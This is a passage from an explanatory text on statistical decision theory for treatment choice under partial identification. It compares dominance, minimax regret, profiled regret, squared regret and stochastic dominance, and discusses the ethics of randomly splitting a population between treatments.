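Dominance can fail to eliminate any rule even when the trial is informative. In the earlier one-patient trial, the standard treatment works for half of patients. If the new treatment's success rate at home may differ from its trial rate by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, a trial rate of 0.4 allows a home rate from 0.2 to 0.6, and a trial rate of 0.6 allows one from 0.4 to 0.8. In both cases, either treatment may be better.

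Suppose that one rule dominates another, and consider the states in which the trial rate is 0.4. On average, the dominating rule must give the new treatment to at least as many people as the other rule does if the treatment is better at home, and to at most as many if it is worse. But the trial result has the same distribution in all of these states, so each rule's average share treated is also the same. The two rules must therefore treat equal shares on average when the trial rate is 0.4 and, by the same reasoning, when it is 0.6. If a planner treats a share a after a failure and b after a success, these averages are 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.4a + 0.6b. Together they determine a and b, so the two rules are identical and neither dominates the other. Even "treat after a failure" is undominated. For example, it has lower mean regret than "treat after a success" (0.04 against 0.06) when the trial rate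 is 0.4 and the home rate is 0.6.

For a trial with N patients, the same argument needs N + 1 trial rates at which it is unclear which treatment is better, because the average share treated is a polynomial of degree N in the trial rate.

José Luis Montiel Olea, Chen Qiu and Jörg Stoye prove a general version for normally distributed estimates in Theorem 1 of *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They show that every rule is admissible if welfare is linear in the share treated and, for every μ in some interval, τ can be either positive or negative. If the planner has estimates from several studies, an open set of their true effects replaces the interval.

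The proof has the same two steps. If a rule d′ dominates a rule d, both must treat the same share on average for every μ in the interval, because each such μ is consistent with states that favour opposite treatments. Let f(x) be the difference between the shares that the planner treats under d′ and d after an estimate x. The average of f is then zero for every μ in the interval. With a standard error of σ, that average is proportional to

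∫ f(x) e^(−x²/2σ²) e^(μx/σ²) dx.

This is a Laplace transform, which can be zero throughout an interval of μ only if f is zero, except possibly on a set of estimates with zero probability. Statisticians call this property completeness. So d′ and d are the same rule, which contradicts the assumption that one dominates the other.

If the trial effect equals the population effect exactly, then by Karlin and Rubin's theorem every rule that is not a threshold rule is dominated by one that is. If the two effects might differ by a tenth of a percentage point, or by any smaller amount, no rule dominates any other. The change is less dramatic than it sounds. "Always treat half" can have lower mean regret than the empirical success rule, which treats everyone if the estimate is positive, only when μ and τ have opposite signs, and |τ| is then less than h. Its advantage is therefore at most h/2, or a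 twentieth of a percentage point here, while its disadvantage in other states can be many percentage points.

### When the errors are bounded

The result depends on how the estimate varies. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye give an example in which the estimate's error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and τ lies within 1 of μ. Always treating half the population has the same mean regret as a coin flip for the whole population. A rival rule treats no one if the estimate is below −2, everyone if it is above 2, and half the population otherwise. An estimate above 2 implies that μ is above 1 and τ is positive, so treating everyone is right. The rival rule is never worse than the coin flip and is better whenever estimates below −2 or above 2 can occur, so it dominates the coin flip.

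Completeness fails in this example. The sign of τ is in doubt only if μ lies between −1 and 1, and the estimate then always falls between −2 and 2, where the two rules agree. The rules can therefore differ for estimates outside that range without differing in any of the states where the sign of τ is in doubt.

With normal errors, every estimate is possible for every μ. Suppose the rival treats everyone if the estimate is more than 20 standard errors above zero, and half the population otherwise. If μ is zero and τ is negative, such an estimate has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, and if it occurs, the rival does more harm than "always treat half". That is enough to prevent the rival from dominating. Such an improbable harm is not a good reason to choose between the two rules, so the theorem reflects the strictness of the definition of dominance more than the merits of always treating half.

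Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye extend the theorem to other families of data that are complete in a slightly weaker sense. They do not know whether this condition is necessary. Their proof does not cover a normal estimate with uniform noise added, no matter how close the sum is to normal.

### Two readings of the theorem

On the pessimistic reading, admissibility is no longer useful, because it is supposed to be the minimum that any sensible rule satisfies and now every rule satisfies it. In one application, researchers can measure a programme's effect only among people whom some incentive drew into it, and a planner wants to know whether to extend the programme to others. Extending it when the estimated effect is strongly negative is an undominated policy.

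On the optimistic reading, the theorem is reassuring for researchers who have proposed new methods for these problems, because for any given rival, each method does better in some state. For example, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide's *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* guards against the worst case for what the data cannot determine and averages over what the data can. This changes the loss function, so it was not obvious that the resulting rules were admissible under the original one.

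The pessimistic reading is more convincing, because if no rule is dominated, admissibility gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. Bayesians and their critics then cannot use dominance against each other. A planner whose prior covers every state will still avoid dominated rules, but so will a planner who chooses a rule at random. A minimax-regret planner need not worry that one of several tied rules is dominated, but must still choose among them, and under partial identification there can be infinitely many.

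### When minimax regret ignores the ambiguity

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, set out the solution for a single normal estimate with standard error σ. If h is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the empirical success rule, which treats the trial effect as the population effect, minimizes maximum regret. It is the only rule that does so if h is strictly smaller than this threshold. If h is larger, infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret.

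The cut-off comes from the states in which the trial effect is zero. Population effects of h and −h are then both possible and produce the same distribution of data, so the mean regrets in those two states add up to h, and no rule can keep both below h/2. A rule is therefore minimax-regret if its mean regret is at most h/2 in every state.

When the population effect is as favourable as possible, τ = μ + h, mean regret is (μ + h) times the average share left untreated. At μ = 0 it equals h/2 if the planner treats half the population on average. As μ rises, the loss per untreated person rises but the share left untreated falls. Mean regret can stay at or below h/2 on both sides of μ = 0 only if these changes exactly cancel at that point, which requires the average share treated to rise at a rate of 1/(2h).

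Under the empirical success rule, the average share rises at a rate of 1/(σ√(2π)), which equals 1/(2h) when h = σ√(π/2). If h is larger, this rate is too high, and a planner who follows the estimate so closely does badly when the trial effect is slightly negative and the population effect is positive. If h is smaller, the rate is too low to keep regret down to h/2, but no rule has a higher rate, so the empirical success rule is still the best available.

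Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the cut-off is about 5 points. A planner who thinks the trial might be off by 4 points ignores that possibility, but one who thinks it might be off by 8 points must use another rule.

### Infinitely many minimax-regret rules

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye compare two rules for the case where h exceeds the cut-off. Under the smooth rule, which earlier work by Stoye had found, the share treated after an estimate x is Φ(x/√(2h²/π − σ²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under their own piecewise-linear rule, the planner treats no one if x is below −w, everyone if x is above w, and a share (x + w)/(2w) in between. The number w is the positive solution of

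w = h × [1 − 2Φ(−w/σ)].

Under both rules, the average share treated rises at a rate of 1/(2h) at μ = 0, and mean regret never exceeds h/2. Any weighted average of the two has the same properties, so there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. The table shows the shares calculated for this example, with σ = 4 and h = 8, where w is about 7.5.

| Estimate (percentage points) | Empirical success rule | Piecewise-linear rule | Smooth rule |
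|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When h is above its critical value, no rule with a single cut-off is minimax-regret. If the planner has several estimates, no rule that compares a weighted sum of them with a cut-off is minimax-regret either, provided the range for τ changes smoothly with the true effects. A planner could technically avoid splitting the population by using, say, the seventh decimal of the estimate as a coin toss, but such a rule would be hard to defend in public.

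Officials may be reluctant to split a population, so Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye look for the rule that does so least often. Among minimax-regret rules that treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically and whose share rises fastest near zero, this is the piecewise-linear rule (Theorem 4). The reason is again that the average share must rise at a rate of 1/(2h) at μ = 0. The average share rises faster there when a rule moves from treating no one to treating everyone closer to zero. Within a given interval around zero, a straight line spreads this rise most evenly, so it reaches the required rate in the narrowest interval.

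The interval is always narrower than the range of doubt, because w is smaller than h. With σ = 4 and h = 6, w is about 4.3, so after an estimate of 5 points the planner gives everyone the new treatment, even though the estimated range for τ runs from −1 to 11. With an estimate of 4 points and a standard error of 4, the planner starts to hedge only when the possible bias exceeds 5.9 points, although the estimated range includes negative effects once the possible bias exceeds 4.

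Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian programme that subsidized college for students who met cut-offs for ability and family wealth. They ask whether the government should raise the ability cut-off by 38 points. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students at the cut-offs. If the effect were the same for other students, the change would lose about $6,400 per student. If the effect on the chance of attending college can change by up to half a percentage point per point of ability, h is about $4,100, and the rule is to leave the cut-off alone. If it can change by up to one percentage point, h is about $8,200, and the rule is to raise the cut-off with probability 11%. At one and a half points, the probability is 24%. The recommendation therefore depends on rates of change that Qiu and Stoye admit are ad hoc.

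The advice can also lead a planner to discard useful evidence. In an example from Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, a planner has estimates from two other countries, whose measured differences from the planner's own country are 7.5 and 7.9. The standard errors are 3.9 for the more similar country and 2.4 for the other. Under both the smooth and the piecewise-linear rule, the planner ignores the second estimate, although it is more precise and comes from a country only slightly less similar.

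### What happens in large trials

As a trial grows, σ shrinks and h does not, so h eventually exceeds the cut-off. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, note that large-sample theory then gives little guidance, because too many rules have the same maximum regret in the limit. They propose letting h shrink in proportion to 1/√N, for N patients, so that the two kinds of uncertainty stay comparable. The cut-off of √(π/2) standard errors reappears in the limit. If a trial is so large that sampling error hardly matters, they recommend treating the estimate as the true trial effect μ and using the share for a planner without data, which is (μ + h)/(2h) when μ lies between −h and h.

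The piecewise-linear rule approaches this share as σ goes to zero, but the smooth rule does not. If μ = 1.1h, a planner with unlimited data knows that the population effect is positive, yet the smooth rule still withholds the treatment from 8% of the population.

### Profiled regret

The piecewise-linear rule does not have lower maximum regret than the smooth rule, and it does not dominate it. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye compare the two by what they call profiled regret. For each value of μ, this is a rule's largest mean regret over all values of τ consistent with that μ. One rule dominates another in profiled regret if its profiled regret is no higher at any μ and lower at some μ.

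Taking the worst τ at each μ makes it possible to compare rules again, because two states with the same data and opposite signs of τ no longer count as separate points where a bad rule might do well. The table gives profiled regret in percentage points for σ = 4 and h = 8, also calculated for this example.

| Rule | μ = 0 | μ = 1.3 | μ = 4 | μ = 8 | μ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success rule | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
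| Piecewise-linear rule | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Smooth rule | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Always treat half | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Every minimax-regret rule dominates "always treat half", whose profiled regret is lowest at μ = 0 and equals the others' maximum there. The piecewise-linear rule also has lower profiled regret than the smooth rule at every μ except 0, so it dominates the smooth rule. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove this when

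e^(−w²/2σ²) × [h/(σ√(π/2))]³ ≤ 1

and allow that the condition might fail for some values. In fact it holds whenever h exceeds the cut-off. By the definition of w, the ratio in square brackets is 1 divided by the average of e^(−s²/2) for s between 0 and w/σ. Jensen's inequality puts that average at e^(−w²/6σ²) or more, so the cube of the ratio is at most e^(w²/2σ²).

The empirical success rule is not minimax-regret here, but neither of the other two rules dominates it in profiled regret. Its maximum profiled regret is only 0.2 points higher, and at a trial effect of 8 points its profiled regret is more than a point lower. A planner who expects treatments that do well in trials to do well elsewhere could reasonably prefer it.

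### Sets of priors

A planner who has probabilities for the trial effect μ, but none for where τ lies within its range, can average profiled regret over μ. This average equals the worst average regret over all priors that share those probabilities for μ but differ arbitrarily about τ. The approach is a compromise between a Bayesian planner, who uses a single prior, and a minimax planner, who uses none. Because "always treat half" is dominated in profiled regret, it can never be optimal for such a set of priors if they cover every μ.

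*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways of using a set of priors. The planner can choose a whole rule before seeing the data, guarding against the worst prior in the set, or wait for the data and then guard against the worst prior given the result. With a single prior, both approaches lead to the same decision. With a set of priors they generally lead to different decisions, because a planner who waits can guard against a different prior after each result, while a planner who chooses in advance faces one prior for all of them.

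They also find that randomizing can be the best choice even after the data are in. Suppose a huge trial has established that μ is 4 points, and h is 8, so the population effect could be anything from −4 to 12. Treating a share z of the population gives a regret of 4z if the effect is −4 and 12(1 − z) if it is 12. The larger of these is smallest at z = 75%. As in the x-pox problem, splitting the population limits the worst error.

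If the trial is smaller and the planner's updated probabilities for μ follow a bell curve centred on 4 points with a standard deviation of 4, the best share rises to 92%. Less precise data therefore lead to less splitting. The planner averages over uncertainty about μ, and under mean regret, averaging favours all-or-nothing choices. Only uncertainty that the planner does not average over gives a reason to split. The cut-off of 1.25 standard errors for minimax regret reflects the same contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty.

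### Squaring regret

A planner who squares regret before averaging it faces no such cut-off, because the minimax rule is then always fractional. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, the share treated after an estimate x is

e^(2ax/σ) / (e^(2ax/σ) + 1),

which is the logistic rule from the problem without ambiguity except that the constant a is smaller than 1.23. It falls towards zero as h grows. With σ = 4 and h = 8 it is about 0.47, so an estimate of 4 points leads the planner to treat 72% of the population, compared with 92% if h were zero. Even an estimate of 12 points leads to only 94%.

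The least favourable prior also differs between mean regret and mean square regret. When a minimax planner splits the population under mean regret, the worst case is a trial effect of zero, so the estimate carries no information about the sign of τ. Under mean square regret, the worst cases are trial effects of aσ and −aσ, with τ equal to aσ + h and −(aσ + h) respectively. The estimate is therefore informative about the sign of τ, and the planner treats a share equal to the posterior probability that τ is positive under this prior.

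Squaring regret also lets dominance eliminate rules again. In the example of the foreign trial, "treat after a success" has mean square regret of 0.112 in the bad state and 0.048 in the good one. That rule treats 70% of the population on average. Treating exactly 70% whatever the trial showed would reduce mean square regret to 0.078 in the bad state and 0.014 in the good one. In general, if the share a rule treats varies with useless data, always treating the rule's average share dominates it, because the variation adds to the variance of regret without lowering its mean.

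Threshold rules can be dominated even when the data are informative. If the trial effect is bounded in both directions, the argument from the problem without ambiguity still applies, and moving a small enough share of the population to the other treatment after every result lowers mean square regret in every state where the two treatments differ.

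## Which measure of performance should dominance compare?

In the running example, a planner who averages regret finds that "treat after a success" dominates the 10/90 rule, which treats 10% of the population after a failure and 90% after a success. A planner who squares regret before averaging it finds that the 10/90 rule dominates instead. Both planners use the same states, trial and definition of dominance, so they disagree only because they measure performance differently. They need either a reason to prefer one measure or a way of comparing rules that does not depend on which measure they choose.

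### Comparing whole distributions

In 2023, Manski and Tetenov proposed comparing the whole distribution of loss in each state, rather than only its mean. They suspect that statisticians settled on mean loss partly from habit and partly because von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage had derived expected utility from axioms, which later theorists found less compelling. Under their proposal, one rule is stochastically better than another in a state if its regret is no more likely to exceed any given level and less likely to exceed at least one. A rule is inadmissible only if a rival is stochastically better in at least one state and, in every other state, is either stochastically better or has the same distribution.

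By a standard theorem, a stochastically better rule has a lower average value of every strictly increasing function of regret. A stochastically dominated rule is therefore also dominated under mean regret, mean square regret and any increasing measure of welfare. Planners can all discard such a rule, even if they disagree about the curvature of the regret or welfare function.

For singleton rules, the test gives the same result as ordinary admissibility. In any state, a singleton rule's regret is either zero or the full gap between the treatments, so the probability of choosing the wrong treatment determines the distribution of regret. Lowering that probability lowers mean regret and makes the distribution stochastically better. "Treat after a success" errs 10% of the time in each state and a fair coin toss errs 50% of the time, so the coin toss is worse by every measure. The choice of measure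 matters only when fractional rules are allowed.

In either state, the singleton rule "treat after a success" has regret of 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.4 with probability 0.1. The 10/90 rule has regret of 0.04 and 0.36 with the same probabilities. "Treat after a success" is less likely to have any regret, but the 10/90 rule is less likely to have regret above 0.36. Neither rule stochastically dominates the other, so a planner who rejects "treat after a success" because of its squared regret must accept squared regret as the measure of performance.

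The same is true of the case against fractional rules. In this example, every rule that treats at least as many people after a success as after a failure is admissible by the stochastic test. Suppose a rule treats a share *a* after a failure and a larger share *b* after a success. In the bad state it never treats more than *b*, and it treats more than *a* in only one trial in ten. A rival that is at least as good there must treat at most *a* after a failure and at most *b* after a success. By the same reasoning, a rival that is at least as good in the good state must treat at least *a* after a failure and at least *b* after a success, so the rival is the same rule. Even "always treat half" is admissible by this test, although "treat after a success" has a fifth of its mean regret.

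Planners can also respect stochastic dominance by comparing a percentile of regret, much as banks track the losses they might suffer on a bad day. The table gives four measures for the running example. Each figure is the same in both states, so the rule with the lowest figure in a row dominates the other two by that measure.

| Measure of regret | Treat after a success | 10/90 rule | Always treat half |
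|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.2 |
| Mean square | 0.016 | 0.0144 | 0.04 |
| 95th percentile | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

If one trial in ten is misleading, a planner who looks at the 80th percentile ignores the misleading trials, whereas the 95th percentile mostly reflects them.

Charles Stein's result also depends on comparing average error. Manski and Tetenov simulated problems with three means, where the James–Stein estimator has a lower average total error than the sample means. When all the true means were zero, its distribution of errors was not stochastically better than that of the sample means, because errors above about 12 were more common. A later version that never shrinks the means past zero looked stochastically better in every case they tried, but they have no proof.

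The stochastic test is hard to dispute, but it eliminates few rules. Manski holds in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that there is no optimal way to choose among the rules that remain, only reasonable ways. Anyone who wants dominance to eliminate more rules has to defend a particular measure of performance.

### The case for bending regret

Switching from "treat after a success" to the 10/90 rule raises regret by 0.04 in nine trials out of ten and lowers it by 0.04 in the tenth. In a population of a million, each change amounts to 40,000 recoveries. The 10/90 rule is better only for a planner who minds losing the last 40,000 more than nine times as much as losing the first 40,000. A planner who squares regret minds it 19 times as much, and so prefers the 10/90 rule.

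Kitagawa and colleagues see no compelling argument for looking only at the mean. They show how fragile all-or-nothing choices are using the trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where changing one outcome would switch everyone to the other treatment. Under a flat prior, the new treatment has about a 53% chance of being better, and the success rates of the two treatments typically differ by about 3 percentage points. Treating everyone is therefore close to an even bet, with a few points of the entire population's success rate at stake.

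A planner who averages regret can reply that the switch loses almost nothing in expectation because the treatments are so nearly tied. The example will trouble someone who already dislikes such bets, but it gives others no reason to dislike them.

Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for a person who anticipates regret and judges some states likelier than others. As Kitagawa and colleagues describe the result, this person chooses as if minimizing an overall index of the regrets in different states, and doubling every regret doesn't change how the index ranks options. One version of the index averages a power of regret. Hayashi calls the person regret-averse when that power is above 1, as with squared regret.

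This model differs from the planner's problem in two ways. The planner measures regret against a choice made with full knowledge of the state, which is not among the available rules, and the welfare from a given share depends on the state. The first difference does not matter here, because in any single state "always treat" or "never treat" does as well as a choice made with full knowledge. Kitagawa and colleagues note that both departures are standard in statistical decision theory and leave the full reconciliation open.

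The axioms show that a regret-averse planner can be coherent, but not that a planner should be regret-averse. They also cannot single out squared regret, because the same framework includes a generalization of Savage's minimax regret.

### Options that nobody uses

Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change it. Under mean regret, adding one changed the minimax-regret share but not the list of dominated rules. Under squared regret, dominance also depends on which options are available.

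The third treatment from the earlier discussion of minimax regret never works in the bad state and works for 95% of patients in the good one. Adding it raises the regret of every rule that uses only the two original treatments by 0.05 in the good state. There, the mean square regret of "treat after a success" becomes 0.0225 and that of the 10/90 rule becomes 0.0241. The 10/90 rule therefore no longer dominates, although neither rule gives anyone the third treatment and each produces as many recoveries as before. A different split, 7% after a failure and 95% after a success, still dominates "treat after a success". But a planner told that one rule dominates another would not expect that dominance to depend on a treatment neither rule uses.

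Menu dependence also causes trouble when a planner decides in stages. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi 2008) gives an example with three mutually exclusive options.

| Option | Payoff (state 1, state 2) | Largest regret with all three available | Largest regret with only f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| g | 4, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| h | −1, 5 | 5 | not available |

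Someone who minimizes the largest regret picks f from the full list. If they first discard h, intending to take f, they then pick g under the same criterion. Hayashi proves that full consistency over time requires that choices not depend on the available options at all, so the problem is not limited to minimax regret. A ministry that rules out one drug in spring and chooses between the others in autumn could undo its own plan in this way.

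Hayashi defends regret on the grounds that a choice can be wrong only relative to the available alternatives. A planner who cannot buy a drug makes no mistake by not using it. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. That reading suits minimax regret, since a planner who minimises average plain regret under a single prior never violates this independence condition.

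Ambiguity is not an adequate defense of squared regret. Consider a Bayesian planner who assigns equal probability to the two states, has no trial data and minimizes expected squared regret. The planner gives the new treatment to 50% of the population when there are two treatments, and to 56.25% when a third becomes available. The planner has a definite prior, so ambiguity cannot explain the change.

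The choice of performance measure depends largely on whether regret is a feeling or an accounting quantity. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models people who suffer when their choice turns out to be inferior and who may therefore prefer fewer options. A shopper might understandably limit their options for this reason, but a ministry that kept a promising drug off its list to avoid regret would not help its patients. *Producing Policy Recommendations* offers an accounting interpretation, in which worst-case regret is the largest bill the planner could face if it had to compensate each wrongly treated person for the loss. The bill is a sum of individual losses, which favours the plain average. Squaring would make sense if large bills were disproportionately hard to pay.

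### Putting the aversion into welfare instead

A planner who dislikes unpredictable outcomes could apply a concave function to the success rate, as Manski and Tetenov did in 2007, rather than to regret. Dominance would then not depend on the menu. If the function is as mildly concave as a logarithm, the undominated rules are still the threshold rules, so the planner would split treatment much less than under squared regret.

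Let W be the success rate obtained and W* the best achievable one. Curved welfare transforms each success rate before taking the difference, so the loss is f(W*) − f(W). Nonlinear regret transforms the difference, so the loss is g(W* − W). Under curved welfare, the loss in falling from a success rate of 30% to 10% is the loss from 30% to 20% plus the loss from 20% to 10%. For nonlinear regret to give the same losses, g(0.2) would have to be twice g(0.1), but if g squares regret, it is four times as large. The two losses therefore agree for all rules and success rates only if f and g are straight lines, and Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the planner may rescale one of them.

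A welfare function and squared regret can give the same dominance relations without agreeing fully, because dominance compares rules only within a state. In the running example, some welfare function ranks rules in each state exactly as squared regret does, but it must be almost flat just below a success rate of 50% and steep just above it, so it cannot be concave. If we add a third state in which the new treatment works for 99% of patients, no welfare function can match squared regret in every state, because it would have to follow two different curves over the same range of success rates.

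So the welfare function cannot replace squared regret in every case, and the planner has to decide what is worth avoiding. Under squared regret, a success rate of 10% where 50% was possible is as bad as 50% where 90% was possible. Under a concave welfare function, the first is worse. The concave function seems the better description in a pandemic, where the fear is that hardly anyone survives. Squared regret fits an official who will have to explain to an inquiry how far the outcome fell short of what was achievable.

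### One decision or many

The case for squaring regret also weakens when the planner makes several decisions. Suppose a ministry faces two separate problems like the running example, each with its own one-patient trial, and squares its total regret. In every combination of states, its mean square regret is 0.0352 if it uses "treat after a success" in both problems and 0.0392 if it uses the 10/90 rule in both. With three or more such problems, assigning any fixed share of patients against the trial result, the same after a success as after a failure, gives a higher mean square regret than not splitting at all.

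Errors in independent trials partly cancel, while the cost of splitting accumulates. Over ten decisions, the 10/90 rule leads to less total regret only if more than five of the ten trials mislead, which has a probability of about 1 in 7,000. Squared regret is therefore most plausible for a rare decision with large consequences, and least plausible for an agency that approves dozens of unrelated drugs a year. (Regret that is uneven across groups is another matter. The adolescents harmed by the mentoring programme that Kitagawa and colleagues studied gain nothing when some other programme goes well.)

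### Objections to splitting in practice

The ethical objection raised over x-pox was that splitting violates "equal treatment of equals". Manski replies that equal chances are enough, and cites random drug testing and the American Green Card lottery as accepted precedents.

The reply works better for some splits than for others. Suppose a patient considers the two states equally likely. Before any trial, the patient has a 50% chance of recovery with either treatment, so an even lottery between them doesn't lower that chance. After a success, the chance is 82% with the new treatment and 50% with the old one. A lottery that gives the new treatment to 90% of people lowers each patient's chance to 78.8%. Every patient who cares only about recovering would vote against it, and no individual patient benefits from its protection against a large collective mistake.

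Manski's comparison with clinical trials has the same limit. It applies to an even split made in ignorance, or to a split where no feasible data could settle the question, but not to withholding a treatment that is probably better.

Splitting can also cost money, since a health service must stock two treatments, train staff in both and track who receives which. In the running example, a fixed cost worth just over one percentage point of the success rate would cancel the advantage of the 10/90 rule under squared regret. Such costs are one reason to prefer the minimax-regret rule that splits least often when data cannot show which treatment is better. They matter less where a hospital must keep the old treatment anyway, for instance for patients who cannot tolerate the new one.

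The political argument for splitting was that rival groups can bargain over the share of people who get each treatment. Manski suggests that the US drug regulator, which now either approves or refuses a drug, could set a ceiling on sales that rises as evidence accumulates. He also raises the possibility of letting people trade their assigned treatments, as draftees in the American Civil War could hire substitutes. Trading would keep the shares fixed and might make them more acceptable, but wealthier patients would be more likely to get the treatment that looks better.

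### What would change each side's mind

A planner who averages success rates should be indifferent between a certain rate of 30% and an even chance of 50% or 10%. One who firmly prefers the certain 30% has a reason to stop averaging success rates, but not to square regret, because a concave welfare function can explain that preference. Justifying nonlinear regret requires further evidence, which could come from offering the planner the same gamble twice, once where the best achievable rate is 50% and once where an unused treatment would have achieved 95%. If the planner will give up more to avoid the gamble in one case than in the other, the distance from the best option matters in itself, and no function of the success rate alone can represent that.

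A planner who squares regret should ask whether the 10/90 rule's advantage ought to disappear when a drug that neither rule uses is added to the list, and whether the decision is really a single one. A planner who answers no to either question has a reason to return to plain regret or to curved welfare. Most applied work has not put these questions to the officials who would use the rules. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes expected regret as the mainstream choice of loss and says that the econometrician usually picks the loss function to obtain theoretical results.
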